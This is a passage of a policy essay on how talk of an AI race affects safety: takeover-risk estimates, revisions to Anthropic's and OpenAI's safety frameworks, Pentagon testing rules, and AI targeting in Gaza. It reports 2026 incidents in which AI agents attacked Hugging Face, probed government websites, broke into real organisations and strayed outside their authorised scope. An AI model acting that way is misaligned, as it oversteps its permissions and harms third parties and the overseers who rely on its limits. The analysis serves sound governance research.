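Gan's scenario illustrates how a short lead could help. AI takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point of the takeoff and about three more to complete it. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the danger falls in the second half. A leader six months ahead could slow down only then and spend nine months on the second half before a rival on the same path caught up. In that case, a lead of a few months would be very valuable, if the leader recognised the dangerous period when it arrived.

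Slowing down evenly is less effective. Starting from full speed, cutting research enough to add one month lowers the probability of disaster only from 75% to about 73%.

If an advantage in chips gave the leader ten times its rival's computing power, it could also do only as much capability research as the rival and use the rest for safety. By Gan's formula, this would lengthen the takeoff from 18 months to about 33. The extra 15 months fit well with Alexander's estimate, although Gan's result assumes that quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research.

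In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates the probability of an AI takeover under five plans that require different amounts of political will. He puts it at 7% under the most ambitious plan, in which strong international cooperation allows ten years for safety work, and at 75% under the least ambitious, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

These estimates are one researcher's judgments, and the plans differ in effort as well as time, so the gap between 7% and 75% does not measure the value of a lead. Greenblatt's safest plan also depends on cooperation. A country six months ahead of a determined rival could not take ten years, and even the 24-month lead Anthropic hopes for would give it only a fifth of that time.

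A company with a lead also may not use the time for safety. The leader in *Racing to the Precipice* uses its whole lead for safety because it gains nothing by winning sooner, but real companies can use that time to win customers or build a stronger model.

### Whether China is racing for the same goal

The example assumes that if America stayed out, China would build the dangerous system anyway. Alexander doubts that China is currently trying to. He describes a "fast follow" strategy in which China accepts models one to two years behind America's while it develops its own chips, and tries to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. He argues that a government that believed in superintelligence would not be so relaxed about the gap. He makes an exception for DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng.

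Anthropic agrees that Beijing prioritizes using AI throughout the economy, but says the government is also highly motivated to lead and has invested tens of billions of dollars in AI and chips. Anthropic also points out that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line after which one side has won for good. If there is no finish line, being first matters less, and a country has less reason to accept a large risk for a lead of a few months.

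Chinese institutions take different views of the danger. In early 2025 one of the country's top seven officials warned at Davos against unrestrained competition in AI, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence but ranked it a medium-to-low priority, because it thought such a loss of control unlikely in the near term. By September 2026 China's AI regulator was flagging loss of control, according to a headline in the newsletter.

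China has done less to build institutions that test for these dangers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the American and British institutes, mainly represented China in international discussions and did not appear to be set up to test frontier models.

A country that thinks superintelligence is far off has less reason to race towards it or to prepare for it. If America convinced Chinese leaders that superintelligence was near and decisive, they might take safety more seriously, or they might start racing, as Americans believe they already are. Alexander hopes that American safety rules would help the people in China who argue for caution. This is plausible but depends on how much influence those people have.

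### The missile gap and the Manhattan Project

Governments have misjudged rivals before. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, American officials predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, using photographs from new spy satellites, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had.

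The belief formed easily because the Soviet programme was secret and Soviet leaders boasted about it. Analysts assumed that the Soviet Union would build as many missiles as it could, and the US Air Force, arms manufacturers and opposition politicians all benefited from the alarm. Better information corrected the estimate within about four years. But America went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded its own force.

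The Manhattan Project began with a more reasonable fear, that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Germany started a uranium programme the next year. But in 1942 the German army gave up hope of producing a bomb in time for the war. By the end of 1944 an Allied intelligence mission had captured papers showing that Germany was nowhere near one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project after learning this, but hardly anyone else did. By then there were other intended uses for the bomb, above all against Japan, and work continued at full speed.

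In both cases officials learned that the rival was weaker than they had feared, but the weapons programme continued. Two examples do not show that such fears are usually mistaken, and the Soviet Union did race to build an atomic bomb, which it tested in 1949. But the cases are a reason not to assume that America would stop racing if China turned out not to be racing.

America's monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 is some evidence against Anthropic's argument that talks on safety go best when America has a large advantage. In 1946 America offered to place atomic energy under international control, but it would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries reached no agreement before the monopoly ended, in part because the Soviet Union saw the offer as a way to keep it weak. Stalin might have refused any offer, so this one case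 proves little, but Chinese officials are similarly suspicious of American proposals today.

An error like the missile gap is less likely with AI, at least about what Chinese models can do, because anybody can download the open ones and test them. But testing models can't show whether Beijing is trying to build superintelligence, so exaggerated fears about its goals could last much longer than overestimates of its models.

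### Who promotes the idea of a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could undermine cooperation on responsible development. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based largely on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes how technology companies have promoted the idea of a race in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. In an essay against safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance".

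Companies that want contracts or fewer rules have an obvious reason to make this claim, but officials had their own reasons to worry about China. Showing that lobbying created the race would require evidence that it changed officials' minds.

Positions on chip exports are a better test of whether somebody believes the lead is vital. Alexander points out that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, say the rules would help China but also favour selling it advanced chips. Supporters of the sales reply that China will be slower to develop its own chips if it can buy American ones. Alexander thinks China will develop them regardless, and he estimates that the sales would damage the American lead far more than the rules would.

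## Company safety thresholds under competition

The safety limits that AI companies set for themselves are probably the most vulnerable to competition, because a company can relax them without anyone else's approval. Twelve developers had published frontier safety frameworks by the end of 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have made some of their requirements depend on what their rivals do, yet both held models back in 2026 when competitors were close behind.

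### From threshold to safeguard

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2.2, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, had a threshold for CBRN weapons. A model reached it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such weapons. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company would take these steps:

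1. It checks whether a new model is notably more capable than the last one it fully tested. A fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, is enough. So are six months of accumulated improvements.
2. If the model is notably more capable, Anthropic tests whether it is unlikely to reach the threshold, even if people later improve it with widely available methods.
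3. If Anthropic can't show this, it treats the model as having crossed the threshold.
4. It then applies stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These must withstand persistent attempts at misuse and keep criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic also checks that the model doesn't need even stricter ones.
5. Once the safeguards are ready, it can release the model. Until then it must bring the risk down to "acceptable levels" by other means, or restrict deployment and further training.

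Much of the policy's strength comes from the third step, under which doubt leads to more protection. For this reason, Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, before anyone had shown that the model could help a novice build a weapon.

The weak point is the word "acceptable", because Anthropic had no set figure for a tolerable level and its executives had to judge for themselves how much risk to accept. Engineers could calculate whether the valve on the chemical tank was good enough because society had set a tolerable rate of gas releases.

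### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic described version 2.2 of its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The original 2023 policy was more explicit about what this could mean. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind.

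Anthropic could revise the policy at any time, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the general pledge with promises for three situations. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out these promises in an appendix on competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
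| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed the competitors' safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

In the first situation, Anthropic would behave much like the leader in *Racing to the Precipice*, which uses its lead to work on safety. But this situation may rarely arise, because Anthropic's closest rivals are other American companies at the frontier. The second promise no longer applies if even one competitor is careless.

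Version 3.0 also used "highly capable" narrowly, to mean a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. A model whose only dangerous ability was helping people make biological weapons would not trigger any promise to delay. Anthropic instead promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against that danger, whatever its rivals do. The company therefore kept its existing safeguards but gave up a promise about what it would do if future safeguards were not ready.

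Anthropic's main justification for weakening the pledge is what it calls a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused and others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. This is the argument that careful developers should lead, applied to a company's own rules. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen when it weakened the pledge.

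Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the change. It said its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity", unable to show whether biological risks were low or high. It also said that American politics had turned against regulation and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. RAND says that reliable protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

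GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, mentions a further justification. The old policy gave a company an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been crossed, because it might then have to pay for costly safeguards or stop work. This is a good objection to letting a company judge its own thresholds, but a weaker objection to the pause itself, because an outside body could have decided when a model crossed a threshold. The new policy has a similar flaw, since Anthropic still decides whether its model is highly capable and whether the company has a significant lead.

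Anthropic did add disclosure requirements. Every three to six months, it must publish a report on the risks of its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify those risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Outsiders can learn more about the risk from these reports, but the reports don't limit it.

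After readers of version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* asked for clarification, the company added in April that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. By July, version 3.4 (2026) stated that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the three promises did not cover. Because that wording describes an attitude, it would be hard to hold the company to it.

### Changes that had nothing to do with rivals

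Anthropic has also relaxed its rules without mentioning competition. According to its revision log (Anthropic, 2026), it once finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed work.

In May 2025, the same month it first applied its ASL-3 safety standard, Anthropic removed the standard's requirement to protect model weights from sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that people seeking weapons were more likely to trick the model than to steal it, and that few employees could steal it anyway. That may be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just as it began to apply.

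Version 3.0 dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the threshold for novices, leaving only chemical and biological ones. Anthropic's announcement did not mention this.

Anthropic changed its threshold for new kinds of weapon twice in 2026. In February it set the threshold at a model that could significantly help threat actors, such as expert-backed teams, make chemical or biological weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. In May it raised the amount of help needed to meet the threshold, so that a model had to be able to substitute for experts so scarce that there might be only hundreds of them. It also lowered the required destructiveness of the weapon to about that of COVID-19.

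A month later Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of this threshold, though it thought the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the February wording, that finding might have met the threshold if the weapons in question were destructive enough. Anthropic says it revised the threshold to track the threat better. Outsiders can't tell whether early results from the model influenced the new wording. The revision probably had little practical effect, because neither version required a delay.

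### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels for each danger it tracks. A model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches the Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can engineer a biological threat entirely by itself once connected to laboratory equipment. At that level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

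With the same revision, in April 2025, OpenAI said it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

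The reasoning makes sense for a single company. If anyone can get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model mostly inconvenience honest users. But the same reasoning can lower standards everywhere. Suppose five companies all have good safeguards and one removes them. Attackers switch to its model, and each of the other four can show that relaxing its own safeguards would add little risk. If all four do so, attackers will still have four models to use even if the company that first removed its safeguards restores them.

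OpenAI's conditions, especially the promise to announce any adjustment, would slow this process. They wouldn't necessarily stop it, because a company can be more protective than the worst developer and still not be very safe.

Google DeepMind also said in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, since some safeguards do little for society unless they are widespread.

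OpenAI's clause drew criticism at the time, according to Fortune (2025). Critics also objected that the new framework made it voluntary to test a model's ability to spread disinformation. The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI said it was releasing models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. Competition probably contributed to that pace, and it can shorten safety reviews even if the written thresholds stay the same.

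### How the frameworks score

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have improved their scores without new research.

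The results on risk tolerance matter most for the dispute about harm-based thresholds. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. They mostly relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without an explicit tolerance still has an implicit one, set by the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't easily examine it or notice when it rises.

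They also found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification and that several measured their own risk against competitors'. Most used phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development.

The scores have limits. They measure what a company promises on paper, and its behaviour might be better or worse. The criteria build on earlier work by some of the same researchers, from SaferAI. The study also came out before version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so it doesn't show how much the weaker pledge would have lowered Anthropic's score.

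OpenAI comes closer than Anthropic to a limit based on harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But it does not say what probability of such harm it would accept, only that it will "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Its leaders can also reject the recommendations of its internal safety group, subject to oversight by a board committee. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) bases the conclusion in its title on an analysis of which actions the framework requires and which it only encourages or allows.

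Laws have begun to give company safety frameworks some force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fine is tiny compared with the billions companies spend on training. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, or to keep their more ambitious promises in a different document. OpenAI now publishes a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European requirements, and Anthropic also handles legal compliance separately from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

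### Starting from intolerable harm

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) want companies and governments to start by estimating how bad each outcome would be and how likely it is, and then decide which combinations are intolerable. To use invented figures, a government might tolerate an accident that kills ten people once every hundred years, but one that kills a million only once every ten million years. Both limits allow an average of 0.1 deaths a year. A government that particularly feared large disasters could make the second limit stricter.

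Raman and colleagues would set each threshold some way below the feared level of danger, to allow for errors in the estimates. They would also have people from outside the companies help set it, which is closer to Starr's view that the public should decide which risks to accept.

They would also compare a model's effect with a suitable base case, to separate a minimal increase in risk from a substantial one. If the base case includes rivals' newest models, each release makes the next one look less dangerous. OpenAI avoids this at the High level in biology by comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons gives the AI models of 2023 as an example of a base case. So a rival's release should not change whether a model counts as dangerous, though it could change the safeguards OpenAI requires.

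The first draft, from November 2024, covered only malicious uses of advanced capabilities. After workshop feedback, the researchers added large-scale discrimination and economic disruption. They cite *Mind the Gap*, which warns that focusing on future capabilities can draw attention away from present hazards.

However, their proposal does not supply the missing numbers. Raman and colleagues deliberately set no red lines and concede that estimates for rare catastrophes may span a very broad range. Their definition of intolerable risk even includes "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms", which would be very hard to turn into a threshold because people disagree about which changes are unwelcome. They argue for setting "good, not perfect" thresholds now, on the grounds that waiting for precise estimates could mean acting only after the harm has occurred.

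### Pauses and withheld releases in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in the second half of 2026, so competition does not always override caution. Capability thresholds explain only some of these decisions.

Incidents have twice led OpenAI to pause training. It paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, Axios reported in August. It paused training again in September after disclosing that agents had probed American government websites, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI's framework already called for safeguards against misaligned behaviour before the company made wide internal use of a model with High hacking ability. The Hugging Face attack suggests that those safeguards failed or did not cover the test in which it occurred.

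OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the best example of a company applying a safety threshold. In August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and had paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls. In September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities, according to Axios. OpenAI's framework required safeguards at this level even during development, so it probably influenced what the company did. But OpenAI decided for itself when the safeguards were sufficient, and it began releasing a restricted version within days.

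The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is less clear. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved the model's planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. That finding concerns how the model behaves, whereas a capability threshold concerns what it can do. The framework does require a report on misalignment for models with dangerous capabilities. That requirement may have contributed to the decision, as may two months of embarrassing incidents.

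Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into real organisations during badly configured tests, so incidents are the most likely cause here too.

The company's later steps were more deliberate. Amodei reports that embedded evaluators have begun work at Anthropic. He presents the delay to its next model and its other voluntary actions in November as first steps towards the laws he wants, and he hopes to formalise these measures over time. No threshold required them, and Anthropic delayed the model although it had close rivals, so it was more cautious in this case than its own policy demanded. Outside pressure does not explain the evaluators well, because Anthropic promised in September to admit them, before the White House accord called for similar steps.

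In June, government restrictions forced Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. Neither company could have ignored those restrictions to keep up with the other.

These decisions show that companies can act cautiously under competition, at least for a while. They are weaker evidence about the situation Anthropic had in mind when it gave up its pledge, in which a company waits so long that careless rivals overtake it, because most of the voluntary delays lasted weeks and the companies could end them when they chose.

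### Did competition displace a standard?

Anthropic's revision meets more of the conditions for displacement than any example in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, which predates the revision. Anthropic replaced a written rule that was in force with a narrower one, and cited competition as the main reason in the new text. It also appealed directly to catastrophic risk, arguing that the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused.

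The policy refers to competing AI developers in general, though, and does not mention China. Anthropic had other reasons for the change, some of them good, such as the difficulty of interpreting its tests. It also had a commercial interest in avoiding a pause. Its habit of loosening requirements for practical reasons suggests it might eventually have changed the pledge even without a race.

OpenAI's clause is a weaker case because it allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards in future but does not show that the company has done so.

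Competition weakened a promise about procedure. Neither company gave up a harm-based threshold, because neither had one. Anthropic never put a number on "acceptable" risk, and OpenAI has a number for the severity of harm but none for its probability.

Talk of a race may also have helped to prevent governments from setting a harm-based threshold. According to Raman and colleagues, 27 countries and the European Union said at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that they would define thresholds for severe AI risks before the next summit, in Paris. At the Paris summit, in February 2025, Vance told the audience that he had come to talk about opportunity. Khlaaf and Myers West later found that governing bodies still had not agreed on a tolerable level of risk. Talk of a race could explain the failure, but so could the difficulty of estimating the risks. Drafts from the negotiations, or testimony from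 the officials involved, would be better evidence of the cause than the order of events.

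## Military and nuclear safety standards under competition

Armed forces and nuclear regulators, unlike AI companies, had written safety standards long before anyone spoke of an AI race. American officials have loosened some of these standards since 2025. They usually gave reasons in the documents they signed, so readers can check whether they cited an AI catastrophe, a foreign rival, demand for electricity or a general wish for less regulation.

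### How the Pentagon rates a hazard

The Pentagon's main safety standard, MIL-STD-882, dates from 1969 and applies to a system when the contract requires it. Engineers list the hazards, rate each one by severity and probability, reduce the risk and check that the reduction worked. They should design a hazard out if they can. Otherwise they add protective devices or warnings, and they rely on training and procedures only as a last resort.

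Under this standard an accident is "catastrophic" if it could kill one person or cost $10 million. People who discuss catastrophic risks from AI usually mean thousands of deaths or more. The table shows the ratings for two levels of severity, using the standard's example values for probability.

| Chance of the accident during an item's life | Death ("catastrophic") | Permanent partial disability ("critical") |
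|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | High | High |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium |
| Less than 1 in a million | Medium | Medium |

A programme manager can accept a medium risk, but a serious risk needs a more senior official's acceptance, and a high risk needs that of the service's top acquisition executive. The standard therefore allows a system that is likely to kill somebody, as long as a named official accepts the risk in writing. If fear of a rival made officials willing to accept more risk, safety could fall without any change to the text.

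Engineers can seldom calculate how often software will fail, so they base the amount of checking on how severe an accident could be and how much control the program has. A program that fires a weapon by itself needs much more analysis than one that advises an operator. This approach could understate the danger of an AI system whose operators nearly always take its advice.

Verification and validation, the last two parts of TEVV, can give different results. A translation program could pass verification by meeting its specification on clear recordings, but fail validation on the noisy radio channel where soldiers would use it.

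Accidents helped to create these habits. In 1991 a software error in a Patriot missile battery let through an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers, according to *Off Target* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. Engineers can trace such an error through the code, but they can't do this with a neural network, which learns its behaviour from data. The paper gives the example of an agent that learned to reach a coin at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent ignored it and kept going right. Tests on the original courses would have found nothing wrong, so the old methods need additions before they can work for AI.

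### Task Force Lima and the testing office

The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima in August 2023 to study how it could use generative AI. It closed the task force in December 2024 and created the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell to try out such systems quickly. Khlaaf and Myers West object that the task force evaluated general capabilities instead of starting from a particular military use and its hazards. They say the new cell was meant for "rapid user-centric experimentation" and that the Pentagon gave few details about testing. They also quote the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, who had warned that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

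Rivalry played some part in this. When the Pentagon announced the cell, its chief digital and AI officer warned that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were adopting AI faster. But neither body repealed a safety standard, and experiments can be useful in testing if officials wait for the results. The complaint is that the Pentagon did not apply its existing standards.

The Defense Department next cut enforcement. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support, which was expected to save about $300 million a year. He cited redundant work and the need to get weapons to the troops faster.

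This decision looks more like general cost-cutting than a response to an AI race. The office oversees tests of ships, aircraft and missiles as well as software, and the administration was reducing staff across the government at the time. The cut still matters for AI because it left fewer independent testers just as the Pentagon wanted to use many more AI systems.

### "Speed wins"

Hegseth set out his AI strategy in a memorandum of 9 January 2026 from the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Defense Department. He called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

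Hegseth did not define "alignment". CNAS, which calls the strategy's urgency appropriate, takes it to mean whether an AI system pursues the goals its users intend. The word can also mean agreement between offices, and the surrounding sentences are about learning quickly and shortening cycle times. Whichever he meant, he ranked delay as the greater risk without estimating either risk.

His instructions to the Department of War are more concrete than the slogan:

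- Officials must remove "blockers", which include "test and evaluation and certification" as well as contracting and hiring rules.
- A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.
- The newest AI models should be available to the forces within 30 days of their public release.
- Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use".

Thirty days is little time to test a model for one military job, let alone many, and testers would need to repeat much of the work for every new model. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the strategy for measuring success by the speed of adoption rather than by reliability or performance. This is a little unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of each system's effect on missions, although he did not ask for a maximum error rate.

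The January memorandum is the best military evidence that talk of a race can weaken a standard, because the person with authority over testing called testing an obstacle and cited the race as his reason. He never mentioned extinction, and he wrote of "adversaries" without naming China. He also left MIL-STD-882 in place. To show that the race caused a particular safety requirement to be dropped, critics would need a record of what the Barrier Removal Board waived and why.

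### A partial return to testing

In June President Trump ordered the national-security agencies to test AI more and adopt it faster. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires rigorous "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of the agencies' AI. It gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for these tests and 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. That directive, last revised in 2023, does not ban fully autonomous weapons, but it requires that weapons allow appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

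Trump also rescinded President Biden's 2024 national-security memorandum on AI and its accompanying guidance, which had prohibited some uses and set minimum safeguards for others. This was a written standard in force, so its repeal passes the first part of the test for displacement. Trump cited both deregulation and rivalry, blaming earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and saying that competitors meanwhile deployed AI with little regard for human oversight. But he had promised to undo Biden's AI policies in general, so he might have repealed this one even without a race.

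Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum as a turn towards caution, prompted partly by AI models that got around their restrictions. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) describes it as removing protections and supporting civil liberties in words only. Both can be right, because a government can test whether an AI system works while dropping limits on how the government may use it.

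Later rules also add some safety checks and limit others. Guidance that took effect on 8 September requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Three weeks later, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay when they decide whether to use counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that he barred the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. The first review stays in place, but new risks could go unreviewed if officials treat a software update as immaterial when it changes how a system behaves.

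A lack of independent testing may become a bigger problem than speed. On 30 September Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, a plan for a military command devoted to autonomous warfare. A Senate bill would create a similar command with authority over its own operational tests, according to the National Law Review. That command would be responsible for fielding autonomous systems and would also help judge whether they were ready.

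### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic was already supplying Claude to the Pentagon when Hegseth demanded "any lawful use". Amodei (2026) replied in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, affirming the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies against autocratic adversaries. By "existential" he meant the survival of nations, as Bessent did when he spoke of a Chinese victory. He listed Claude's existing uses, including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

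Amodei refused two other uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital, but thought current models were "simply not reliable enough" and that the guardrails the weapons needed did not exist.

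Amodei's second objection was that a product is unfit for a particular use, as a safety engineer might say, and it has nothing to do with extinction. Khlaaf and Myers West make much the same point about military AI. But Amodei gave no error rate at which he would change his mind, and it is unclear exactly what the use he refused covers. Tan (2026) warns in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

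The Pentagon also had a democratic argument. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", according to Common Dreams. Starr's view of the limited role of experts partly supports this argument. But a "lawful" standard is a poor substitute for a public decision about risk. No American law states how often an autonomous weapon may misidentify a civilian, so a lawful weapon could still be very unreliable.

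On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The company sued, and two courts have since reached different results.

In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled the first designation illegal. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she wrote that the government's record was "slim". She found that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Lin also saw a contradiction in Hegseth calling the company a danger days after he had proposed using emergency powers to compel it to supply its technology, as if the country could not do without it.

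In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the two cases involved different statutes. The statute in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person", so the majority did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared the company might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

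The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own contracts, but Lin's order still blocks the wider ban. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

The dispute suggests that a company can argue for leading in AI and still refuse some military uses. Anthropic risked a contract worth up to $200 million, and rivals who accepted the Pentagon's terms could take its place. But its refusal was narrow. In March the Pentagon was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Amodei had not objected to such operations.

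Anthropic's limits were terms in a private contract, so no public safety standard was lowered in this case. The demand to remove them comes from a strategy about winning a race, but Hegseth made it in a passage against "utopian idealism" and ideological "tuning", and his immediate reason was that suppliers should not restrict lawful operations. A government with no rival in AI might make the same demand.

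### Targeting in Gaza

Anthropic's limits would allow a model to suggest targets as long as a person approves them. The best-known evidence that such approval can mean little comes from Gaza. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with an AI system called Lavender.

The officers said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The army had checked a sample and knew that about 10% of the identifications were wrong. Early in the war, they said, commanders allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant killed.

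The Israeli military disputes this. It says Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, that no AI system decides who is a militant, and that analysts examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous and outsiders can't inspect the system, so the figures rest on the officers' testimony. The Associated Press separately reported in 2025 that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen sharply after October 2023, and that sorting intelligence was one of the uses.

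If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. According to the officers, the army knew the error rate and went ahead anyway. Safety engineers ask for this kind of measurement, but it protects people only if someone has set a maximum acceptable error rate beforehand.

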